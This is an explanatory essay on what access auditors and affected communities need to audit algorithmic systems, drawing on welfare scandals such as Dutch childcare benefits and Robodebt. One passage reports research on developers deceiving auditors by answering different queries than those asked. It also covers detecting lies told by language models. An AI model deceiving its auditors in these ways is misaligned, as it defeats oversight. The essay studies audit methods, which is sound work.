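# Access for affected groups to audit AI systems

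## What does an audit of an AI system need access to?

An audit of an AI system is an evaluation meant to hold the system's owner to account. How much the auditor can establish depends on what the owner lets them see.

A city benefits office pays housing support to 10,000 claimants. Once a year, a program gives each claimant a risk score from 0 to 100, which ranks them by the predicted likelihood of error or fraud in their claim. The office flags everyone who scores 70 or more and sends an investigator. It tells claimants about the visit but not the score. Real governments have run similar systems. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) describes how the Dutch state compared people's records with a set of risk indicators. The legislature gave a few examples, such as a couple who live together but report separate addresses, but the actual risk model stayed secret.

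### Who audits, and on whose behalf

The office is the auditee, the body whose system is being audited. If its own data team tests the score, that is a first-party audit. If it pays a consultancy to do so, that is a second-party audit. A third-party audit is done by someone the office neither employs nor hires, such as a regulator, a university group or a legal-aid clinic. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) make the same distinctions, and the latter classes an audit as third-party if the auditor has no contract with the auditee.

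Other sources use "third party" more loosely. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) report a convention under which a third party is an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit, such as the non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. The convention does not count investigations by journalists and non-profits as audits. The label alone is therefore weak evidence of independence. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), the auditee pays for most of the algorithmic audits now called "third-party".

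An affected group consists of the people a system decides about or acts on, and the organisations they choose or accept to act for them. In the invented city, that means the claimants, their tenants' union, the clinic that represents them and a reporter they give their letters to. The investigators who use the scores belong to the group only if the program also directs or rates their work. Raji and colleagues point out that internal auditors tend to look after the concerns of regulators and customers. A software supplier's customer is the office, not the claimants, which is one argument for giving the claimants' side its own access.

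In practice, affected groups get the least access. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), internal teams typically see everything, trusted outside auditors see part of the system's internals, regulators see part or all of them, and civil society and users can only try inputs and watch outputs. Claimants at the benefits office cannot do even that, because the program has no public page where they could enter a test case.

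### Four levels of access

Suppose the office lets the legal-aid clinic enter made-up claimants and see the results. This is black-box access, which lets an auditor only put inputs into a system and see its outputs. The clinic can enter two claimants who differ in a single detail, such as postcode, number of children or a recent change of address, and check whether the system flags only one of them. It cannot find out why the office uses postcodes or how often investigators find nothing wrong. It also cannot work out how many real claimants the system flags in a district, unless it already knows the characteristics of claimants there. Many auditors of public bodies have less access than this. Zaccour and colleagues found that auditors of public-sector algorithms most often see just a sample of inputs and outputs.

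Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's internals. The office might show the score as well as the flag, or list the fields used to calculate the score without their weights. With the score, the clinic could see that changing one claimant's address raises it from 40 to 68. An auditor who saw only flags would miss this because 68 is still under the threshold. The clinic would still have to guess how the fields combine.

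White-box access gives the clinic the system's full inner workings, which here are the code and the coefficient on every field. The clinic can recompute anyone's score, see that a change of address adds 28 points, and look for combinations of fields that nobody would have thought to test. It cannot tell from the coefficients how the office arrived at them. If the office fitted them to past investigations, and investigators used to spend most of their time in two districts, the training data is skewed toward those districts.

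For that, the clinic needs outside-the-box access, which covers the material surrounding the system: documentation, training data, internal tests and records of use. The clinic can then read the memo that proposed the postcode field, learn whether the office ever tested for bias, and count the visits that turned up nothing. This material is not enough to determine how the current version scores a given person because, as Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, developers can get many different models from the same training data, depending on their other choices.

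Authors draw the lines between these levels differently. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, introduced the term "outside-the-box" and included source code in it, although for a scoring program the code is arguably the inner workings. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), "grey-box" means having logs and deployment records, much of which Casper and colleagues would call outside-the-box. A promise of "grey-box access" therefore means little without a list of what it covers.

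### Measuring a disparity

A disparity metric measures how differently a system treats two groups. For example, the clinic could obtain one year of the office's records and split the claimants by place of birth. A claimant counts as wrongly flagged if the system flagged them and the investigator found no error.

| | Born abroad | Born in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants scored | 2,000 | 8,000 |
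| Flagged | 300 | 400 |
| Wrongly flagged | 240 | 320 |
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 15% | 5% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 12% | 4% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 80% | 80% |

The simplest metric, usually called statistical parity difference, is the percentage of one group that is flagged minus the percentage of the other. Here that is 15% minus 5%, a gap of 10 percentage points. The clinic can correctly add that claimants born abroad are three times as likely to face an investigation without cause. The office can answer, also correctly, that four in five flags are wrong in both groups, as the last row shows, so a flag is equally reliable for each.

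The same clash arose over COMPAS, a tool that US criminal justice agencies use to predict reoffending. As Vadlamani and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica found that the tool had a higher rate of false alarms for Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores satisfied a different notion of fairness, calibration across groups. The two sides disagreed about which measure of fairness mattered, so more data would not have ended the argument.

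To fill in the table, the clinic needed records of use, the outcome of each investigation and every claimant's place of birth, but no code. Place of birth is often missing. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data, sometimes because they never collected it and sometimes because people decline to give it. The office also does not know how many errors it missed among the 9,300 claimants it never visited, so nobody can calculate how good the score is at catching errors. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits on degraded data and showed that sample size and data quality matter too.

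### How much access is enough?

The current debate goes back to two papers from 2024. Casper and colleagues argue that querying a system is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, and so can miss rare failures. An owner who knows the test cases can change the output on those cases without fixing the flaw. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. Casper and colleagues also worry that a poor audit does harm by giving the public false confidence.

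Much of their case for white-box access rests on techniques for neural networks, such as retraining a model slightly to bring out hidden abilities, or using its gradients to search for inputs that make it fail. These techniques matter a great deal for a large language model, but much less for a benefits office whose score is a weighted sum of thirty fields, because a patient reader can go through the coefficients by hand.

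Cen and Alur argue that an auditor needs evidence that can be tied to the system actually in use. Training data, the training procedure and a model's bare structure can't provide this, because each is compatible with many different models. The auditor therefore needs access to the finished model, and they conclude that black-box access is the necessary minimum because it is the weakest form of such access. It also exposes few trade secrets, and an auditor can reuse the same test after the owner has rebuilt the system. They accept that black-box access is not always sufficient, since it doesn't reveal a developer's intentions, for example.

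To decide when an auditor needs more, they treat the audit as a hypothesis test. Write the requirement as a function *g* that must not exceed zero. For the benefits office it could be

*g* = |share flagged in group 1 − share flagged in group 2| − *η*,

where *η* is the gap that the law tolerates. With *η* at 5 percentage points, the table gives 10 − 5 = 5, and the office fails. An auditor with only a sample has to ask whether the evidence is strong enough to reject a starting presumption, and the choice of presumption turns out to matter a lot. If the auditor presumes that the office complies, the office gains by handing over forty case files instead of ten thousand, since forty files will rarely prove anything. If the auditor presumes that it does not comply, the office has a reason to open its records.

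In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internals each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing capacity it had. In the first experiment, the auditor had to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions, across 1,650 small classifiers. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 (on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1), provided the auditor had enough computing capacity to use them. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which an auditor can see without access to its internals.

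In the second experiment, the developer cheated by returning the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor asked about. In the benefits office, the clinic would enter a single mother with a new address and receive someone else's result. Goyal and colleagues scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no output stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they made. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and seeing the layer of the network nearest the output added another 0.06.

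That result is hard to reconcile with Cen and Alur's 2024 claim that black-box results are certain to match how the system would behave in practice, though they also listed manipulation as an unsolved problem. It supports Casper and colleagues' position wherever an auditor has reason to distrust the auditee. The pattern will probably carry over to a real office, but the exact figures will not, because the study used toy classifiers with five input fields and synthetic data.

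The results for language models were more mixed. In a third experiment, the auditor had to distinguish lies from honest replies in four open models. It scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. But on kinds of lies that were absent from the auditor's training, the average score fell to 0.67, even with full access and all the data.

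*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* points out that even white-box access, which lets an auditor see inside the system, is insufficient if nobody can vouch for the material. The office could give the clinic a tidied copy of the code and run another. It could also select data that makes the system look fair. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies an owner who picks the data sample so that the auditor's fairness metric comes out well. In that set-up, a supervisory authority holds the full dataset and can check whether the sample is representative. The clinic would need either the help of such an authority or the full records.

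An owner can be fairly open about a system and still leave out information that an audit needs. The social media platform X has published large parts of the code that picks posts for its users, about 615,000 lines. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the code backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 places where it depends on something missing from the release. For instance, the ranking formula has 30 weights, which all default to 0.0 in the published code. This is like the office publishing the formula "score = *a* × late forms + *b* × changes of address" without the values of *a* and *b*.

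In the case of the benefits office, the clinic should probably ask first for complete records of the system's use, including outcomes and group labels, and then for the coefficients that would explain any gap between groups. It also needs a way to check that the records and coefficients are genuine.

For the most capable general-purpose models, recent proposals tie an auditor's access to how much confidence the audit should give. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out four levels of assurance. The auditor relies on what the company provides at the lower levels and can rule out material deception at the highest, which they concede is not yet feasible. The auditors would be independent experts, and outsiders might get a summary or a redacted report. The EU's code of practice for such models calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock, Tlaie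 and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose defining it by three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They treat time as a separate resource, because some evaluators have had less than a week with a model before its release.

### Routes to access

The clinic can seek access even if the office does not volunteer it. It can file a freedom-of-information (FOI) request, a legal demand open to any member of the public, for documents that a public body holds, such as the memo on postcodes. Each claimant can file a subject access request for the data that the office holds about them and, in some cases, for an explanation of an automated decision. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a national authority can approve vetted researchers to receive non-public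 data from very large online platforms, but platform law does not cover benefits offices. Structured access lets an auditor use a system or its data under set conditions without receiving a copy. In one form, remote execution, the auditor writes the tests, and the auditee runs them on the real data and returns only totals. An audit mandate is a law that requires the owner to have a system audited or assessed, even if no outsider has asked.

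## Why give access to affected groups, and can they do the work?

The office in the invented city could open its records to a regulator or a university group but not to the claimants' clinic. Whether that would be good enough depends on what claimants and their organisations would add to an audit and whether they could carry one out.

### What affected people add

People who live with a system may notice harms that experts do not think to look for. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) argued this from studies of ordinary users who noticed harmful behaviour in daily use and then investigated it. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) gives two reasons why experts miss harms. Experts may lack the cultural knowledge to recognise a harm, and some harms appear only when people use a system in a way the auditor did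 not foresee. At the benefits office, claimants might know that a landlord has renumbered the flats in a tower block, so that forty families have a new address on file without having moved, but an outside statistician is unlikely to test for that.

Researchers have collected cases in which users found problems, but nobody seems to have counted the suspicions that came to nothing. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that some of these investigations led large technology companies to change an algorithm or stop using it. These cases show that users' investigations can have this effect, but not how often they do.

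Experience also shows people only part of what a system does. A claimant visited by an investigator cannot see that claimants born abroad get such visits three times as often as others. Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, in *Community-led AI Audits*, describe an audit of RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. The people it affected were the least aware that it existed. The argument from experience is therefore weaker for a hidden score than for a product that people use every day. It is probably strongest for chatbots that adapt to each user. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) points out that researchers often audit such systems by writing prompts to simulate a use, which can miss harms that arise from how a particular person uses the tool.

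Affected groups also ask different questions. Internal auditors lean toward the concerns of regulators and customers, and Raji and colleagues add that academics may use their access to study whatever is novel in their field. The US standards institute NIST tested facial recognition regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It measured them only after an outside audit had raised the issue, and then found that Asian and African American people were misidentified up to 100 times as often as white men.

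The main source on what professional auditors examine is a 2022 survey, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues. It listed 438 people and 189 organisations with some role in AI auditing, received 152 responses to a questionnaire and included interviews with ten leading practitioners. Of the 56 respondents who had worked on an audit, 77% said that they assess a system's accuracy and fairness, but only 51% check whether people have a way to report harm, and 46% whether the appeals process is good enough. A claimants' union would probably start with harm reporting and appeals, asking how long payments stop during an investigation and whether anyone ever gets a decision reversed.

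Access lets the union choose which questions to pursue and ask good follow-up questions, which often occur to people only once they have seen the records. The union could send its list to a regulator without having access itself, but the regulator would then decide which questions make it into the work plan. This argument seems stronger than the one from experience because it requires only that claimants care about different things than experts do, not that they be more perceptive.

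Affected groups are also not paid by the organisation they audit, and Raji and colleagues gathered evidence from other industries on why this matters. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when the government paid them from a common pool than when the inspected firm paid them. Car owners who can choose their own inspector choose lenient ones. In AI, HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, controlled the scope of an audit it had commissioned and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the result.

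All of this supports using independent auditors, but a university or a regulator can be independent too. The clinic also has an interest in the result, because its clients want the office to lose. That need not disqualify the clinic if the office can check its evidence. According to a journalist who spoke to Costanza-Chock and colleagues, the journalist's team gives its method, data and code to the company it audits because the company has a strong incentive to find mistakes.

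Some defenders of inclusion argue that people subject to a power have a claim to check how it treats them, whether or not their involvement improves the findings. *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of this argument for public services. It argues that what counts as fair depends on values, so audits should let communities apply their own criteria, and that participation can make public institutions more legitimate. This argument fits the dispute over wrongful flags at the benefits office well, because statistical expertise cannot decide which comparison ought to count.

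It is less clear how much access such a claim justifies. Taxpayers have a claim to check the tax authority, but they mostly exercise it through courts, parliaments and public auditors, without seeing any files themselves. The claim is stronger where those channels fail, for example when claimants cannot contest a score because nobody has told them about it.

### Can lay people run an audit?

One objection is that most claimants, tenants' unions and legal-aid lawyers do not know how to audit software. In the best-known experiment on this, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (*End-User Audits*, 2022) asked 17 people without technical training to audit Perspective API, which rates how toxic comments are. Publishers use it to flag or reject comments.

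Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the procedure. A participant rated about 20 comments on a five-point scale. The researchers' tool, IndieLabel, then predicted how that person would rate a much larger set, using the system's training data, which kept each person's ratings separate. The participant picked a topic, looked at the comments on which Perspective API and the prediction disagreed, and wrote a report with examples. An audit took about half an hour. Participants found problems that experts had already documented, as well as less familiar ones, such as veiled hate that the system let through and reclaimed slurs that it flagged.

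Toxicity is a favourable case, though, because the standard is the participant's own opinion. Participants could more easily be wrong about whether a benefits claim contains an error, which is a matter of fact. The simple interface also depended on a good deal of outside-the-box access, and anyone running such an audit against the developer's wishes would first have to obtain a suitable dataset.

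Jackson and colleagues ran a study closer to the benefits office case, recruiting 110 people online to assess written descriptions of 13 government systems, up to three each. Participants rated some systems as riskier than others, and their ratings rose with the severity that the researchers had assigned, though only by 0.14 points per step on a five-point scale. When asked to pick from a list the groups a system might harm, 81.5% picked at least one that the researchers had also identified, though the list made a match easier. On average they found only 52% of the groups the researchers expected, and they often overlooked parents and age groups.

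The study also found that neither income nor membership of a minority group predicted how risky participants thought a system was. If affected people do know more, their knowledge may come from dealing with a particular system rather than from belonging to a group. The study cannot settle this because its participants were crowd workers with no stake in the systems, and an introductory example featuring a social worker may have nudged them toward concerns about equity.

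More recent work gives lay auditors an AI assistant. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) had 71 people try to make a shopping chatbot fail, once unaided and once with AI agents that proposed test prompts, flagged possible failures and drafted the report. With the agents, the success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks. But the suggestions sometimes narrowed what people tried next, and people frequently accepted the agents' verdicts and drafts with little change. Such an audit may reflect what the AI classifies as harm, which undermines the reason for asking affected people. Who takes part in these studies also matters. Of the 24 people who tested *Vipera* (2025), a tool for auditing image generators with AI-generated suggestions, 20 were students at the researchers' own institution.

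None of these experiments tested whether lay people can read code with AI help. Present-day assistants can explain a scoring program of ordinary size in plain language, so a clinic that received the office's code could probably learn without a programmer that a change of address adds 28 points. It would still need a way to notice a wrong explanation, and the behaviour of Park and colleagues' participants suggests that this may be hard. If the score is a weighted sum, the clinic can at least work out a few real claimants' scores by hand and see whether they match the office's records.

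People who object that affected groups lack the skill to audit also somewhat overrate professionals. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors, shown the same conditions, disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. Training and peer review improved inspectors' accuracy and consistency in a randomised trial. An untrained tenants' union would presumably do worse than the inspectors, but it needs much the same training and peer review.

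### Representation, burden and cover

The clinic may not represent all claimants, because its clients are the people who sought legal help, and they may differ from those who gave up. Raji and colleagues report that residents of low-income and minority areas are less likely to complain to their city about street conditions, so an audit based on complaints can miss the people with the most to complain about. Affected people also disagree. In the experiment by Lam and colleagues, some participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed altogether.

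How much representation matters depends on what the audit is for. If the clinic reports a gap in wrongful flags, the accuracy of that figure doesn't depend on whom the clinic represents. Representation matters much more when someone has to decide which disparity is unacceptable, or agree to a remedy on behalf of others. No single organisation should do that alone, and the audit report should include any disagreement among claimants.

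Affected groups also often audit without pay. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues make this complaint about end-user audits and the bounty contests that technology companies run. They argue that these shift the burden onto individuals who may lack the technical knowledge to build a case, and exclude people with poor digital access. Some of the work is also unpleasant, because testing a chatbot for abuse means reading abuse and sometimes writing it.

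Paying affected groups would address much of this. Raji and colleagues suggest that a central fund, rather than the auditee, could pay auditors. The same fund could pay a tenants' union for its time. If the auditee is a public body, someone else would have to control the money.

A more cynical worry is that owners will invite affected people in and then use their presence to deflect criticism. The survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues gives some grounds for it. Of 46 auditors who answered the question, 19 (41%) called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two (4%) linked to documentation that showed such involvement. The second figure probably understates how often auditors involve them, since only seven of the 43 auditors asked to document their process did so, often because of confidentiality agreements. But an internal audit lead at a social media company described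 many "feel-good moments" in workshops and added, "I've never seen any of that translate into model and into code".

Professional auditors fare little better. In the same survey, 65% of auditors said that auditees would not commit to fixing the problems they found, and 80% had recommended changes that the auditee did not make. The sample was mostly American, and the researchers did not systematically include community auditors, so these figures don't measure how community-run audits fare. An owner can also use a watchdog's name without inviting it to audit. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised itself as 100% accurate by a method that it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union.

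The worry that involving affected groups gives the office cover is a good reason to distrust consultation, but a much weaker reason to withhold access. A claimant who attended a workshop can say only that nobody listened, while a clinic that holds the records can publish the numbers. The clinic should refuse any agreement that lets the office decide whether the clinic may publish.

### Making outsiders accountable

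Accredited auditors get access in return for following standards and keeping data secure, and they can lose their credentials if they fail to do so. A tenants' union that leaked claimants' files would still be subject to ordinary law, but it would have no professional credentials to lose. This may be the most serious objection to open-ended access, and *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, is largely an attempt to answer it without excluding such groups.

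They propose an audit oversight board, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. It would set rules on independence, define the scope of audits and discipline auditors who break the rules. It could also vet auditors for access, which need not require companies to hand anything over. NIST, for example, already tests facial recognition models that companies run for it through a custom interface. A national system for reporting incidents would help show which systems need an audit. Finished audits would go into a register, with at least a summary available to the public or to approved applicants.

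Accreditation would be open to public-interest groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics. Auditors could lose their accreditation if they sold information to the auditee's competitors, used the data for other purposes or neglected security. The legal-aid clinic could apply, accept the same duties as a consultancy and face the same penalty for breaching them.

The evidence for the parts is uneven. It is good for payment, which has been tested in a randomised trial, and fairly good for training. Raji and colleagues say the literature strongly supports accreditation, but their sources mostly show that accreditation is common where auditees choose and pay their auditors. They prefer accreditation by a professional body to compulsory licensing, partly because studies of licensing for accountants, dentists and teachers gave mixed results. They also acknowledge that the parts may work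 only in combination, so access may achieve little unless the auditor is also independent.

When Costanza-Chock and colleagues, including Raji, asked people in the field to rank 13 possible regulations, 75 of the 152 respondents put accreditation of auditors last. They nonetheless recommend considering it, but warn that it must not lock out community organisations and journalists. That danger seems real, because a small union is less able than a consultancy to pay for courses, secure servers and insurance. A scheme could avoid this by accrediting a technical partner to hold the data while the union directs the work.

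### An audit without the owner's help

The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish non-profit founded by Gemma Galdon-Clavell, has tried to organise audits along similar lines. In its method, an auditor and a community choose a system together, study its context and map the people involved. They then check what information they can legally get, build alliances and design the research. Finally, they collect and analyse data, then draw up recommendations the community can use, for example in a lawsuit.

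One of these audits concerned VioGén, which the Spanish police use when a woman reports a violent partner. An officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The program adds up the answers with preset weights and assigns one of five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme", which determines what protection the woman gets. Officers may raise the level. According to Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, Eticas approached the Spanish ministry several times from 2018 onwards and offered a free, confidential internal audit. The ministry welcomed the idea but did nothing. In 2021 Eticas decided to audit the system from the outside, together with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of abuse. So the auditor, rather than the women, seems to have chosen the system.

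Without the code or the case files, Eticas relied on interviews and reverse engineering, which means inferring how a system works from what can be observed outside it. More than 80% of the women interviewed described problems with the questionnaire. Many women report an attack while in shock and find it hard to understand the questions or answer clearly. Only 35% had learned their risk score. Eticas also reported that officers kept the risk level assigned by the system in 95% of cases, that 45% of cases were rated "unappreciated", and that only one in seven women who sought police protection in 2021 received it.

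The questionnaire finding is the audit's best argument for involving affected people. An expert with every weight in the formula could have checked the arithmetic without learning that the answers going into it were unreliable. But women who come to an audit through a support organisation are not a random sample, so the 80% may not hold for everyone who files a report.

Other conclusions could not be confirmed without the ministry's cooperation. Eticas takes the 95% to mean that the algorithm in effect makes the decision. But officers may have kept the level because they agreed with it, and to tell the difference an auditor would need cases in which officers wrote down their own estimate before they saw the program's. Eticas also claims that the program gives too little weight to psychological violence and that the number of "extreme" scores depends on what the budget allows, but nobody can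 confirm either claim without the program's weights.

The problem is clearest in the figures on deaths. Eticas found that among women killed by their partners, those without children had systematically received lower scores. To show that the program underrates women without children in general, Eticas would have to make the same comparison among all the women in the system, the great majority of whom were not killed by their partners. Eticas also counts 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had filed a report but had not received a risk level that brought police protection. VioGén only started in 2007, so some of those deaths may predate it. Eticas also reports that only 3% of victims receive a score of "medium" or above, and therefore effective protection, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of one in seven. With the ministry's records, Eticas could have resolved all of these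 questions.

### Who should direct the work?

Experts working alone bring skill and can accept strict confidentiality terms, which makes owners more willing to give them access. They are weaker at choosing which questions to ask, as with NIST's facial recognition tests. An expert audit of VioGén could easily have examined only the formula.

There is much less evidence on affected groups working alone than the literature on lay auditing suggests. Participants in Lam and colleagues' study used a tool that Stanford researchers had built, those in Jackson and colleagues' study followed a prepared protocol with worked examples, and those in Park and colleagues' study had a purpose-built test environment even when they worked unaided. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which describes the design of auditing tools with teachers in Hawai'i, points out that such tools are rarely made for a particular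 community. The users in the everyday cases acted on their own initiative, but they could examine only the outputs they could see. Groups working alone seem good at drawing attention to a harm but much less able to measure how common it is.

In the remaining arrangement, the group sets the questions and technical partners answer to it. One example comes from Serbia, where the government uses a semi-automated system called the Social Card in deciding who gets social assistance. The A 11 Initiative, a Serbian organisation for economic and social rights, wanted a court to rule that the practices behind the system breach human rights standards. Digital Freedom Fund's *Digital surveillance of social protection in Serbia* lists what A 11 planned before going to court, including fieldwork, focus groups, reverse engineering and gathering information from claimants and social workers. A 11 and Eticas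 audited the system together and described it as opaque and prone to errors that social workers have no timely way to correct. A 11 therefore had its own purpose for the audit and a use for the results. However, it lacked the owner's data, and it is hard to tell from outside how many people lost support because of the Social Card rather than for other reasons.

Partnerships can also provide evidence that experts could not get alone. One audit examined a facial recognition system that the insurer Zurich used in Spain to price life insurance. An organisation for people with Down syndrome recruited participants who trusted it and donated their data. To study whether ride-hailing apps treat Roma neighbourhoods worse, Eticas needed to know where Roma settlements were. Official records did not show these locations, but a Roma organisation had its own dataset.

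It is less clear that the communities directed these audits, since they could supply participants or data without deciding what questions to ask. Eticas's guide gives community members a large part in interviews and experiments, but reduces them to "an advisor and an observer" when an auditor can inspect the source code. More access could therefore shift control from the affected group to its technicians, unless the group firmly controls the terms.

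No one has yet tried all three arrangements on the same system, so the case for partnership rests on separate evidence about its parts. At the benefits office, partnership would mean that the clinic holds permission to see the records, hires the statistician and decides with claimants' organisations which gaps to measure. The statistician would have to remain free to report that a suspected gap does not exist.

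## Who found the faults in the welfare scandals, and with what access?

Welfare agencies in the Netherlands, Australia and Sweden have run systems like the one in the invented benefits office. Outsiders later showed that four of these systems broke the law or singled out certain groups. Some had only old payslips to work with, while others had a complete copy of the model.

### Dutch childcare benefits

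In the Netherlands, working parents can claim an allowance towards childcare. For years the tax authority policed these claims harshly, demanding large repayments for small mistakes. In 2013 it introduced a risk classification model, an algorithm that scored applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official to check. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the model gave people without Dutch nationality higher scores, and the authority suspended payments to parents the model selected.

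*Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022), a report by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, gives official figures on the harm. If a parent's debt exceeded a set amount, the tax authority automatically recorded "intent or gross negligence", which barred the parent from a repayment plan based on income. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received this label from 2012 to 2019, and a later check of a sample suggested that it was wrong in 94% of cases. A separate register of fraud signals, which covered taxes as well as allowances, listed almost 250,000 people. Nearly half of the applicants the state has recognised as victims were born abroad.

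Parents noticed the faults first, but each could see only their own case. The lawyer Eva González Pérez represented many parents who had used the same childminding agency and lost their allowances, so she could argue that the authority had targeted a group. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. From 2018, reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws investigated the affair, and members of parliament pressed ministers for documents. The country's highest administrative court accepted the strict repayment policy until October 2019. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

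An individual parent could not tell from any of this whether their origin had played a part. *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, a summary by the Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), explains why parents could not find out. The authority's letters did not mention origin. Judges looked at the written grounds for a decision, not at how the authority had picked the person for a check. Some parents may have seen their own file, but a file typically showed that checks had begun but not why.

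Dozens of parents complained to the Institute, which decided in spring 2021 to look for statistical evidence. It demanded records on everyone who had received the allowance in 2014 (527,838 people) and 2018 (664,036 people). The last of the data arrived in February 2022, and the Institute's staff analysed it on the authority's laptops at its premises. They put people in the "foreign origin" group if they had a foreign or second nationality or had immigrated after 1 January 1989, and compared them with everyone else.

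In 2014 the risk model selected 2.69% of the foreign-origin group and 0.33% of the Dutch-origin group. The Institute compared the two with an odds ratio. The odds of selection are the share selected divided by the share not selected, so

(2.69 / 97.31) ÷ (0.33 / 99.67) ≈ 8.4.

For all types of check together, the shares were 21.38% and 11.03%, an odds ratio of 2.19. The Institute describes this as being selected 2.19 times more often, which slightly overstates the difference, because 21.38% is 1.94 times 11.03%. The odds ratio and the ratio of the shares are nearly equal for rare events such as selection by the risk model.

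The largest gap came from CAF rather than the model. CAF was a programme in which officials investigated suspected fraud around childcare agencies, and it had an odds ratio of 16.10. A rule that picked out high allowances had an odds ratio of 5.60. An auditor who received only the model's code would have missed both gaps.

The Institute did not have to explain the gaps. Under EU case law, a practice that disadvantages a considerably larger percentage of one group raises a presumption of indirect discrimination, and so does a smaller gap that persists over time. The authority must then prove, in each complainant's case, that it did not break the law. The Institute had person-level records, but the calculation needs only four totals for each type of check: how many people in each group the authority selected and how many it did not. A parents' organisation with those totals could have made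 the same calculation years earlier.

Such totals do not show whether the authority had a good reason for the gap. The Institute split the 2014 data by type of childcare, sex and number of children, and the odds ratio stayed between 1.75 and 2.77 in every subgroup. It did not compare how often the checks found real errors in each group, so the authority could still try to justify the difference.

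### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's welfare agency ran a scheme known as Robodebt, which involved no machine learning. The agency compared the annual wages that employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly earnings that claimants had declared. If the figures did not match, it asked the claimant to explain, often years after the event. If the claimant did not reply or could not find the payslips, the agency averaged the annual wages over the year and treated the result as the claimant's income in every fortnight.

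In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$550 a fortnight. The first A$100 earned each fortnight does not affect the payment, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A woman works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job, correctly declares that she has no earnings, and receives the full benefit for 13 fortnights. Her wages for the year are 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The agency applies that average to every fortnight and calculates that each payment should have been (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450 lower. It therefore demands 13 × 450 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

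Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it goes wrong when earnings vary, as they do for casual workers and many students. The error can favour the claimant. For example, someone who earns A$200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose A$50 of benefit, but would lose nothing if their earnings were averaged to A$100 a fortnight.

Claimants could find this fault with payslips and a calculator, and by early 2017 many had. They shared their letters online, and volunteers collected their accounts on a website called Not My Debt. Some appealed, and in March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not by itself establish a debt. The agency did not challenge the ruling, but it continued the scheme. Other claimants could not rely on the ruling because the tribunal did not publish decisions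 at that level.

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took the question to the Federal Court in 2019, first on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. The agency dropped her debt after she sued, which ended the case without a ruling on the method. A second client, Deanna Amato, continued her case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. When the court approved a settlement for a wider group in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million of it.

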